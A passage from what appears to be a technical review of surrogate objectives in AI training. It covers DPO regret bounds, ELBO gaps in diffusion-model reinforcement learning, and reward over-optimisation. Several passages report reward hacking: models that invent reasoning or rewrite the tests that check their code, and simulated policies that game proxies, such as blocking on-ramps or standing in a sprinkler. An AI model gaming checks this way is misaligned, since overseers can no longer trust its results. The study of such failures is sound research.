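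A smaller experiment is harder to interpret. On 100 synthetic pairs of near-identical answers, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. SA-DPO subtracts a margin from m, so for the same model and β its loss is at least as high as DPO's. A model with an SA-DPO loss of 0.003 would therefore have a DPO loss of 0.003 or less, so a higher minimum can't explain why DPO's loss stalled. Mohri and Zhong also report score differences of about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the near-synonyms more, although it was designed to relax the demand to separate them.

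### Regret against all predictors

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a more favourable result. They compare the model with all functions f(x, y, y′), which can give each pair its own margin. They measure how often a predictor agrees with the raters, with half credit for ties, and prove that

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √2 · √(surrogate regret).

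A surrogate regret of 0.02 limits the shortfall to 0.20. Each pair is a binary classification problem, so this is close to the limit of 0.199 for the logistic loss in that setting. Wills and colleagues don't present this part of their work as new.

Their proof, like the one for binary classification, treats each pair separately and then averages. Let η be the share of raters who prefer the first answer, and q = σ(f) the share that the predictor implies. The surrogate regret on the pair is the KL divergence between these shares, so by Pinsker's inequality |η − q| is at most √(regret/2). If the predictor picks the less popular answer, η and q are on opposite sides of ½, so the shortfall, |2η − 1|, is at most 2|η − q|. The same bound holds for ties.

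The limit can be close to the actual shortfall. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer and the predictor favours the second by a tiny amount, the surrogate regret is 0.082, which gives a limit of 0.41. The actual shortfall is 0.40.

The pair from the negative theorem's proof shows why this doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose the largest possible score difference is exactly 0.01. All raters agree on this pair, so an unrestricted predictor can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

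| Margin | Loss | Regret within the class | Regret against all predictors | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.688 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.693 | 1, or ½ with half credit |
| −0.01 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 0.698 | 1 |

For the last two rows, Wills and colleagues' inequality allows a shortfall of about 1.18, so the bound holds but is uninformative. It becomes useful when the regret against all predictors is small, and no scorer in this class makes that regret small enough. Mohri and Zhong count only the part of the regret that a better choice within the class could remove. That part is tiny here even when the order is wrong.

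### Preferences that no score can express

Making the network larger doesn't always bring the regret against all predictors to zero. DPO gives each answer a single score, so the score differences around any three answers cancel:

[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0.

The ideal margin for a pair of answers is the log-odds of the raters' preference, ln(η/(1 − η)). For three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A needn't sum to zero. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

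The average loss over the three pairs is lowest when all the scores are equal, because the loss is convex and rotating the answers leaves the problem unchanged. The loss is then 0.693, while a predictor that treats each pair separately can reach 0.637. Equal scores get half credit on every pair, so their accuracy is 50%. Ranking the answers A, B, C would agree with the raters 56% of the time, and treating each pair separately would raise this to 67%. Equal scores therefore minimise the loss but fall short of even the best ranking that scores can express, much as they did for the party invitation with three plausible folders.

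Wills and colleagues measure this obstacle with what they call the triangle-curl. They add the log-odds around a triangle of three randomly drawn answers, square the sum and take the average. The result, I, is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, the sum is 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 in one direction and −2.08 in the other. If each draw is equally likely to give A, B or C, the three answers are all different with probability 2/9, and otherwise the sum is zero, so I = (2/9)(3 ln 2)² ≈ 0.96.

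The lowest surrogate regret that score-based models can reach is at most I/24 plus a term for how well the class can approximate the best scores. A larger network can shrink the second term but not I. In the example, I/24 is 0.040 and the actual minimum is 0.038. This minimum is lower than the difference between 0.693 and 0.637 because a third of random pairs compare an answer with itself. The lowest regret is also at least δ²I/6 if all actual and predicted preference shares lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. With δ just below ⅓, this lower bound is about 0.018.

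Triangle-curl doesn't always produce the wrong order. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply 69% for the third, so I is positive and the loss can't reach its unrestricted minimum. Minimising the loss still ranks the answers A, B, C, which is the best order.

### The influence of the reference policy

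So far, a pair has counted as correctly ordered if training raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. The preferred answer can still be the less likely of the two. In the first example, if its probability rises from 1% to 1.5% while the other's stays at 2%, the margin is positive but the other answer is still more likely.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other. If the reference policy makes the other answer e^c times as likely, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on the pair is at most ln(1 + e^(−βc)). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.127 for c = 20 and 0.009 for c = 47. Values of c this large are not unusual for long answers. In the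 preference data that Yang and colleagues examined, the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 46.7.

Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-trained models they tested, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs of answers correctly on common data sets. They also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. When its validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

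Yang and colleagues claim that this kind of ranking decides whether DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective. Let δ be the log of the preferred answer's probability divided by the other's, and Δr the difference in reward. The optimal policy under RLHF has

δ\* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

According to their theorem, the two methods are equivalent if and only if δ\* is positive for every pair. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, δ\* was zero or negative for 45.5% of pairs.

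The condition doesn't determine whether the optima agree. If the data contain both possible labels for each pair, in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, DPO's loss on the pair is lowest at δ = δ_ref + Δr/β, whatever the sign of this number. Chen and colleagues show that this is also the RLHF optimum. If every copy of a pair has the same label, DPO's loss keeps falling as δ grows, so minimising it doesn't give the RLHF optimum even when the condition holds. Yang and colleagues' proof that the condition is necessary relies on such one-sided labels. They construct a policy with a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum, and the same construction works when δ\* is positive.

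The condition does show whether the RLHF optimum makes the preferred answer more likely than the other. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer, so Δr ≈ 0.85, and let β = 0.1 and δ_ref = −20. Then δ\* ≈ −11.5, and the other answer is still about 100,000 times as likely. DPO has the same optimum if the labels are in the right proportions. The pair is in the right order by Wills and colleagues' measure but not by Chen and colleagues'.

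A poor reference policy seems to harm DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data, used the resulting model as the reference policy, and ran preference training on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17%, compared with 24% to 28% for their own method, which adds a margin based on the reference policy's probabilities.

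### Better ratios and worse answers

Both measures of order compare only two answers and ignore everything else the model might write. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 20%, the rejected answer 20%, and a third, worse answer 60%. Training changes these to 10%, 1% and 89%. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the pair is in the right order by either measure. But users see the preferred answer half as often as before, and the worst one nearly nine times out of ten.

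This can happen because, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains, DPO's loss constrains neither the absolute probabilities of the two answers nor where the remaining probability goes. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer from −250 to −310 and that of the rejected answer from −260 to −440. The difference grows from 10 to 130. At β = 0.1, that increase of 120 gives a margin of 12 and a loss of about 0.000006, even though the preferred answer has become far less likely.

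*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier work links this "likelihood displacement" to pairs whose answers are similar by the model's own measures. These are also likely to be the pairs that a limited model can't separate. A larger margin in the loss doesn't prevent displacement, since the model can reach that margin by making the rejected answer even less likely.

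Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the quality of the answers Pythia 2.8B generated during DPO training. At first the win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. As the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy continued to rise but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still decreasing. Minimising the surrogate still improved the model's ranking of the answers in the data, but that ranking was no longer a good guide to the quality of generated answers.

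## Variational bounds: a gap that differs from model to model

DPO uses the probability that a language model assigns to an answer. Most language models generate text from left to right, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive words. Other models can generate text or images but can't feasibly compute how probable a particular output is. Developers train many of them on a variational bound, a computable substitute for the logarithm of that probability (the log-likelihood). The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood differs from model to model, so the model with the best bound may not have the highest likelihood.

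### The evidence lower bound

Suppose a model describes each email x using hidden variables z, such as its topic. The email's probability, p(x), is the sum of p(x, z) over every possible z. With 100 yes/no hidden variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms.

Variational methods use a simpler distribution q(z) as a guess at the posterior p(z|x), which gives the probabilities of the hidden variables for that email. Since p(x, z) = p(x)p(z|x), every z that q allows satisfies

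ln p(x) = ln[p(x, z)/q(z)] + ln[q(z)/p(z|x)].

Averaging over z drawn from q gives

ln p(x) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ p(z|x)).

The first average is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which we can estimate from a few samples from q. The second is the KL divergence between q and the true posterior. This divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood.

Suppose there are only two topics, with p(x, work) = 0.03 and p(x, leisure) = 0.01. Then p(x) is 0.04, the log-likelihood is −3.22, and the posterior is 75% work and 25% leisure. A guess of 50% each gives an ELBO of −3.36, so the gap is 0.14.

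To turn this into a loss, let T be −ln p(x) and U be −ELBO, both averaged over the data. U is an upper bound on T, and the gap is the average KL divergence. The bound is tight for a model only if q matches that model's posterior for every email. In practice q comes from a limited family; training could close the gap for every model if q could be any distribution.

A common restriction is to treat the hidden variables as independent. Suppose that, under one model, an email is equally likely to be about work from a colleague or about leisure from a friend, with no other combination possible. An independent approximation must put all its probability on one of these two combinations, because otherwise it gives some probability to an impossible one and the KL divergence is infinite. The smallest possible gap is therefore ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A second model in which topic and sender actually are independent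 has no gap, so it can have the better ELBO even if its log-likelihood is up to 0.69 lower per email.

### Choosing the wrong model

Suppose model A has a log-likelihood of −10 and a gap of 3, while model B has a log-likelihood of −11 and a gap of 0.5. Their ELBOs are −13 and −11.5. Maximising the ELBO selects B, although A assigns the data about 2.7 times as much probability as B does.

The gap inequality allows a regret of up to 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the actual regret is 1. B has the better bound because its advantage in the gap exceeds its disadvantage in the log-likelihood.

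One way to tighten the bound is to draw several values of z, average the ratios p(x, z)/q(z), and take the logarithm of the average. In the two-topic example, using two samples halves the gap. Halving the gaps for A and B gives bounds of −11.5 and −11.25, so B still has the higher bound. The gaps would have to shrink by a factor of more than 2.5 before A had the higher bound.

Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, found that this kind of training selects parameters with systematic errors. Simpler choices of q sometimes led to smaller errors than more elaborate ones. This is possible because a looser bound with a nearly constant gap can rank models better than a tighter one whose gap varies between models.

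### Lowering a lower bound

A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and fills in a few at a time, in no fixed order. The probability of an answer is an average over all the orders in which the model could have filled it in, and a 256-token answer has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible orders. To estimate the ELBO, developers mask random tokens in a finished answer and record the log-probabilities the model gives the masked tokens. Here q is the random masking procedure, which has no adjustable parameters, so the gap depends only on the language model.

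*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that generates two tokens, each A or B. Suppose the model chooses at random which token to fill in first. Writing AA takes two predictions in either order, so its probability depends on four predictions. That probability is the average of the two orders' probabilities, while the ELBO is the average of their logarithms. The bound is tight if both orders give AA the same probability.

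| Predictions of A | Left token first | Right token first | Probability of AA | Log-likelihood | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| One 0.01, three 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.128 | −2.06 | −3.34 |
| One 0.01, three 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.64 | 0.324 | −1.13 | −2.64 |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a checker gives each a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to that prompt. If two of six answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right answers each have an advantage of ⅔ and the wrong ones −⅓. Training adjusts the model to increase the average of each answer's advantage times its log-likelihood.

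Replacing the log-likelihood of a correct answer with the ELBO is fairly safe, because raising the ELBO raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. If the bound is tight at the start, any increase in the ELBO means that the log-likelihood has increased too. If there is already a gap, the log-likelihood can fall while the ELBO rises, but it can't fall below the new value of the ELBO.

For a wrong answer, training lowers the ELBO, but the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make the answer less likely. From the first row of the table to the third, the ELBO falls by 1.25, but AA becomes more likely. If the 0.01 in the second row were zero, the ELBO would be minus infinity, but the model would still produce AA one time in eight.

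### Sandwiched Policy Gradient

Wang and colleagues' method, Sandwiched Policy Gradient (SPG), uses the ELBO for answers with positive advantages and an upper bound on the log-likelihood for the rest. Multiplying an upper bound by a negative advantage gives a lower bound, so SPG's objective never exceeds the true one.

The upper bound starts from the ratio w = p(x, z)/q(z), whose average over q is p(x). For any β ≥ 1, the average of w^β is at least p(x)^β, so

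ln p(x) ≤ (1/β) ln(average of w^β).

This still involves whole paths from masked tokens to text. SPG therefore uses a separate average for each token, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. SPG drops the constant during training because it doesn't affect the gradient.

Without the constant, the formula may not be an upper bound. Suppose the two-token model always writes AA if it starts on the left, but gives both A's zero probability if it starts on the right. The probability of AA is ½, but the formula gives only ¼ at β = 1. At β = 2 it gives ½, which agrees with the paper's theorem that the constant is unnecessary when β is at least the number of tokens.

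The experiments used values of β from 1 to 2 for answers of up to hundreds of tokens, so they needed the constant. For 256 tokens, 128 evenly spaced steps and β = 1, the constant is about 318,000. Since no log-likelihood exceeds zero, the inequality is true but doesn't constrain the answer's probability, so any benefit has to come from the formula's slope.

That slope differs usefully from the ELBO's. Suppose the two predictions for a token are 0.5 and 0.01. The ELBO is 50 times as sensitive to a small change in the 0.01 as to the same change in the 0.5, although the 0.5 contributes far more to the answer's probability. At β = 1 the formula is equally sensitive to both, and at β = 2 it is 50 times as sensitive to the 0.5.

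Estimating the upper bound from a few masked samples is noisy and biased, so for penalised answers the main version of SPG averages it with the ELBO. Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open masked diffusion model, on separate tasks. GSM8K and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and Sudoku uses 4×4 puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent when answers can be up to 256 tokens long.

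| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, no further training | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| LLaDA-1.5 (DPO with the ELBO) | 80.5 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| D1 (one-step estimate of likelihood) | 80.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| WD1 (one-step estimate of likelihood) | 81.5 | 37.4 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
| UniGRPO (ELBO) | 82.5 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| SPG, mixture | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

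On the programming benchmark MBPP, SPG scored 50.6%, compared with 45.9% for the best baseline. On HumanEval it scored 39.0%, slightly below UniGRPO's 39.6%. All these scores come from the checkpoint with the highest average test accuracy, so they don't show whether accuracy later fell.

SPG differs from the baselines in several ways, so a second comparison, which changes only how penalised answers are treated, is more informative about the bound. It averages accuracy over three answer lengths.

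| Penalised answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Using the mixture instead of the ELBO adds between 1.0 and 7.6 points. On Sudoku, SPG's average lead over UniGRPO is 27 points, or 19 points with the ELBO alone. SPG also masks tokens block by block, as the model does when generating text. Switching to this from random masking raised the mixture's score on Countdown from 62.8% to 69.9%.

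Another way to keep the ELBO on the correct side is to add a constant to all the advantages in a batch so that none is negative. Wang and colleagues tried this with two training objectives, which averaged 25% and 32% on Countdown, worse than ignoring wrong answers. They argue that lowering the probability of wrong answers helps the model explore alternatives, a benefit this approach loses.

### Drift and training collapse

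Even a bound on the correct side can steer training badly if its gap changes. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, start from the identity

slope of ELBO = slope of log-likelihood − slope of gap.

Where the gap is zero, it is at its minimum, so its slope is also zero and the ELBO has the same gradient as the log-likelihood. Ordinary pretraining maximises the ELBO and tends to keep the gap small, but reinforcement learning can widen it. Jiang and colleagues use the term "double drift" for what follows, in which the ELBO moves away from the log-likelihood and the training direction then moves away from the one that raises the reward. In a two-token model where they could compute everything exactly, the gap grew substantially when training used the ELBO for all answers. The gap with SPG was smaller but still substantial.

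Their remedy, DiPOD, adds a small push to raise the ELBO of every answer the model has just written, right or wrong. On average, this doesn't reinforce the wrong answers, because the gradients of the log-likelihood cancel when averaged over the model's own answers, whose probabilities must add up to 1. The remaining effect is to narrow the gap.

With 256 tokens, adding DiPOD to SPG raised accuracy from 37.8% to 40.0% on MATH500, from 52.0% to 80.1% on Countdown and from 25.1% to 97.6% on Sudoku. The Sudoku gain is probably exaggerated. Jiang and colleagues note that results vary a lot with the random seed, and when Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) re-ran SPG on Sudoku for *GDSD*, it reached 88.2% in the same setting, with 256 tokens and no worked examples in the prompt.

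Tang and colleagues identify two further sources of bias. Many methods divide an answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the model that generated it. If the ELBO replaces the log-likelihood and the gap has changed by 3, this ratio is wrong by a factor of e³ ≈ 20. The ELBO also assumes random masking, whereas the models usually generate text block by block, filling in the tokens they are most confident about first. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work from 2026 in which such mismatches caused training to collapse.

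Their method, GDSD, doesn't use likelihoods. It takes the model's earlier predictions for a partly masked answer, raises or lowers their log-probability in proportion to the answer's advantage, and trains the model to match the result. On LLaDA, the basic version averaged 89.4% on Sudoku and 83.1% on Countdown, compared with 86.0% and 81.0% for ESPO, the strongest ELBO-based method on those two tasks. On another model, Dream-7B, a refined version beat ESPO by 19.6 points on Sudoku. The ELBO is therefore unnecessary, but using it didn't hurt results much on LLaDA.

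Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, also avoid using the likelihood of the whole answer by giving each denoising step its own advantage. Working step by step can require a lot of computation. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented an older stepwise method, each update took 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.6 for SPG. Kunde and colleagues reduce the computation by updating only selected steps and estimating the advantages from one-step completions.

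Other researchers keep an approximate likelihood and try to improve the estimate. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes instability to the ELBO estimate's high variance and changes how the model generates answers to reduce that variance. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) approximates the training loss at selected steps, which is faster but loses some precision.

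Experiments on images suggest that the ELBO can be a good choice despite its gap. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampling method while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. The likelihood estimate mattered most. Across different losses, an ELBO computed from the finished image worked better than an estimate from the whole chain of denoising steps. The best method raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as an earlier method that used the whole chain.

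Choi and colleagues' losses include negative advantages, so training also lowered the ELBO of below-average images, apparently without much harm. But they compared the ELBO with another approximation rather than the exact log-likelihood, so their result doesn't show how much harm the gap itself does. They also didn't test text models, where the reports of collapse come from.

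## Learned rewards and bounds that touch only at the starting policy

Unlike the ELBO, which always lies below the log-likelihood, a learned reward overrates some answers and underrates others. It is therefore not a bound, and training a language model to maximise it can make the answers worse. If the learned reward correlates with people's actual preferences on a starting model's answers, one can construct a valid bound, but it is guaranteed to be tight only at the starting model.

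### Over-optimisation with a synthetic judge

Measuring the damage directly would take very many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

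The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling;
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at a divergence of 4 (n ≈ 150), all the improvement would be gone at a divergence of 16 (n ≈ 24 million). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000.

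Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like early stopping. The policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its gold score at a given distance from that point didn't improve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

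These were GPT-3-era models, and the gold model, an imperfect stand-in for people, labelled every pair without error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeats the design with noise in 25% of the labels, since human annotators often disagree. Conservative ways of combining several proxies reduced over-optimisation with and without the noise.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and similar methods also deteriorate as the model moves away from its starting point, often before completing one pass through the data. Models can exploit automatic checks too. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe models that guess an answer and invent the reasoning, or rewrite the tests meant to check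 their code.

### How the tail of the error matters

Suppose an answer has quality G, which averages 0, and the proxy gives it the score M = G + X, where the error X is independent of G. If developers keep only answers that score above t, an answer of quality g passes when X > t − g. An answer one unit better than average is therefore P(X > t − 1)/P(X > t) times as likely to pass as an average one.

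The table assumes that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Error X | Factor at t = 10 | Factor at t = 100 | Average quality at t = 10 | At t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 15,000 | over 10⁴³ | 5.1 | 50 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = x⁻³ | 1.4 | 1.03 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Harder selection keeps improving the answers when errors are normally distributed, but stops helping when they are exponential. When errors follow a power law, harder selection does harm, because an extremely high score is nearly always due to an extreme error, and good answers are hardly more likely than bad ones to have such an error.

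*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results for both extremes. If the factor grows without limit and quality has no upper limit, average quality also grows without limit. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, average quality returns to what it was before any selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the case in between. When quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with mean 0.1, average quality levels off at 0.90 once t exceeds 1. For heavier tails, the paper suggests that even a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may not justify picking fewer than about the top half of candidates.

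Errors that are independent of quality can cancel the benefit of selection, but in the limit they don't push average quality below where it started. Errors that depend on quality can make the average fall without limit as selection strengthens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this with an error that has the same mean and variance at every level of quality but the heaviest tail where quality is worst.

When the error depends on the goal, a lighter-tailed error can do more harm than a heavier-tailed one, contrary to the usual advice. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form of Goodhart's law, the average goal above a threshold m shrinks like (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10η, this factor is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4.

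### KL penalties and rare answers

A KL penalty doesn't rule out the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose the reward under the starting model exceeds x with probability x⁻³, so answers with a reward above 10,000 have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that gives such an answer one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average reward by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

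The reward models they tested didn't look like this. When they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. Results on random strings of tokens were less clear. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.35, the same divergence as picking the best of 1.7 million answers.

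If quality and error were normal and independent, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, so light tails don't explain the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues found. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. The error then depends on what the policy does, which violates the independence assumption.

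Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. This is a little too pessimistic about the tail, since developers can sample the proxy's scores, and light-tailed scores make a heavy-tailed error unlikely. But they can't tell from those scores whether the error grows as the answers get worse.

### A bound based on correlation

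Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume in *Correlated Proxies* that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 on the reference policy's answers, an assumption that developers can partly check.

Let Z and Z̃ be the true reward and the proxy reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference policy's answers. For a new policy π, let q and p be the averages of Z and Z̃ over π's answers. These are the true and proxy gains over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let L be the probability of an answer under π divided by its probability under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's answers.

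The bound takes four steps:

1. On the reference policy's answers, Z̃ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. The average of Z̃ − rZ under π is p − rq. It equals the average of L(Z̃ − rZ) over the reference policy's answers, and since Z̃ − rZ averages zero there, L can be replaced by L − 1.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. So p − rq ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²).
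4. Rearranging gives q ≥ [p − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

The result needs no assumption about tails or independence. It also covers tasks with many steps if L compares the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation. The only restriction is that π never does anything the reference policy never does, because χ² would be infinite if it did.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published a sharper version in April 2026. The true reward is rZ̃ + √(1 − r²)W, where W is uncorrelated with the proxy. Raising the proxy by p requires a divergence of at least p², so only the remaining χ² − p² can be used to lower W. This gives

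q ≥ rp − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

The table shows both bounds for r = 0.5 and a proxy gain of p = 1. The last column gives an upper limit on the true gain, found by changing the minus sign in the newer formula to a plus.

| χ² | Guaranteed gain, 2024 form | Guaranteed gain, 2026 form | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.27 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1.1 | +0.18 | +0.23 | +0.77 |
| 1.33 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |
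| 2.0 | −0.45 | −0.37 | +1.37 |
| 5.0 | −1.87 | −1.23 | +2.23 |

The proxy gain is the same in every row, but the guarantee disappears when obtaining that gain moves the policy too far. Both forms guarantee an improvement under the same condition, that p is positive and p²/χ² + r² exceeds 1.

The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare answers than the KL divergence. The policy that raised the probability of such answers from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ has a KL divergence of about 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

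### Safe at the reference, loose at the best policy

In the notation for losses, let T = −q and let U be minus either guaranteed gain, so that U is an upper bound on T. Since p, q and χ² are all zero at the reference policy, the gap between U and T is also zero there. The gap inequality then implies that the policy with the lowest U is at least as good as the reference policy. One step of a majorise–minimise method gives the same protection.

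This policy need not be the best one. The 2024 bound is exact only if L − 1 is proportional to Z̃ − rZ. Z̃ − rZ is uncorrelated with the true reward, so any such policy has a true gain of zero. The 2024 bound is therefore never tight at a policy that improves on the reference. The 2026 bound can be tight at such a policy, for instance when the policy reweights answers in proportion to the proxy, so that L = 1 + pZ̃, but the best policy need not have this form.

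An example in a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how much the bound can miss. With r = 0.5, the example amounts to a model that receives two kinds of prompt. It gives good and bad answers to recipe requests equally often, and it can only refuse legal questions.

| Prompt and answer | Share of all cases | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe request, good answer | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe request, bad answer | ⅓ | −1 | 0 |
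| Legal question, refusal | ⅓ | 0 | −1 |

The best policy always gives the good recipe. This raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41, with a chi-squared divergence of ⅔. Yet the 2026 bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.41 standard deviations. The guarantee is also negative for any other change to the recipe answers, so maximising the bound leaves the model unchanged. Maximising the proxy alone would have found the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every r between 0 and 1.

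### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in settings where the proxy was known to cause problems. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was based on average speed, and a policy trained on it blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could go faster. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and in a glucose-control task, it put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small gridworld, a robot could make every tomato plant look watered by standing in a sprinkler. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

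The table gives the median true reward over five runs. The KL penalty applies to the policy's distribution over actions, and the χ² penalty applies to its occupancy measure, which is a distribution over situations and actions. For the language model, the two distributions are the same.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
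| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In every environment, training on the proxy alone gave worse results than not training at all, while training with the chi-squared penalty improved on the reference policy. The penalised training achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

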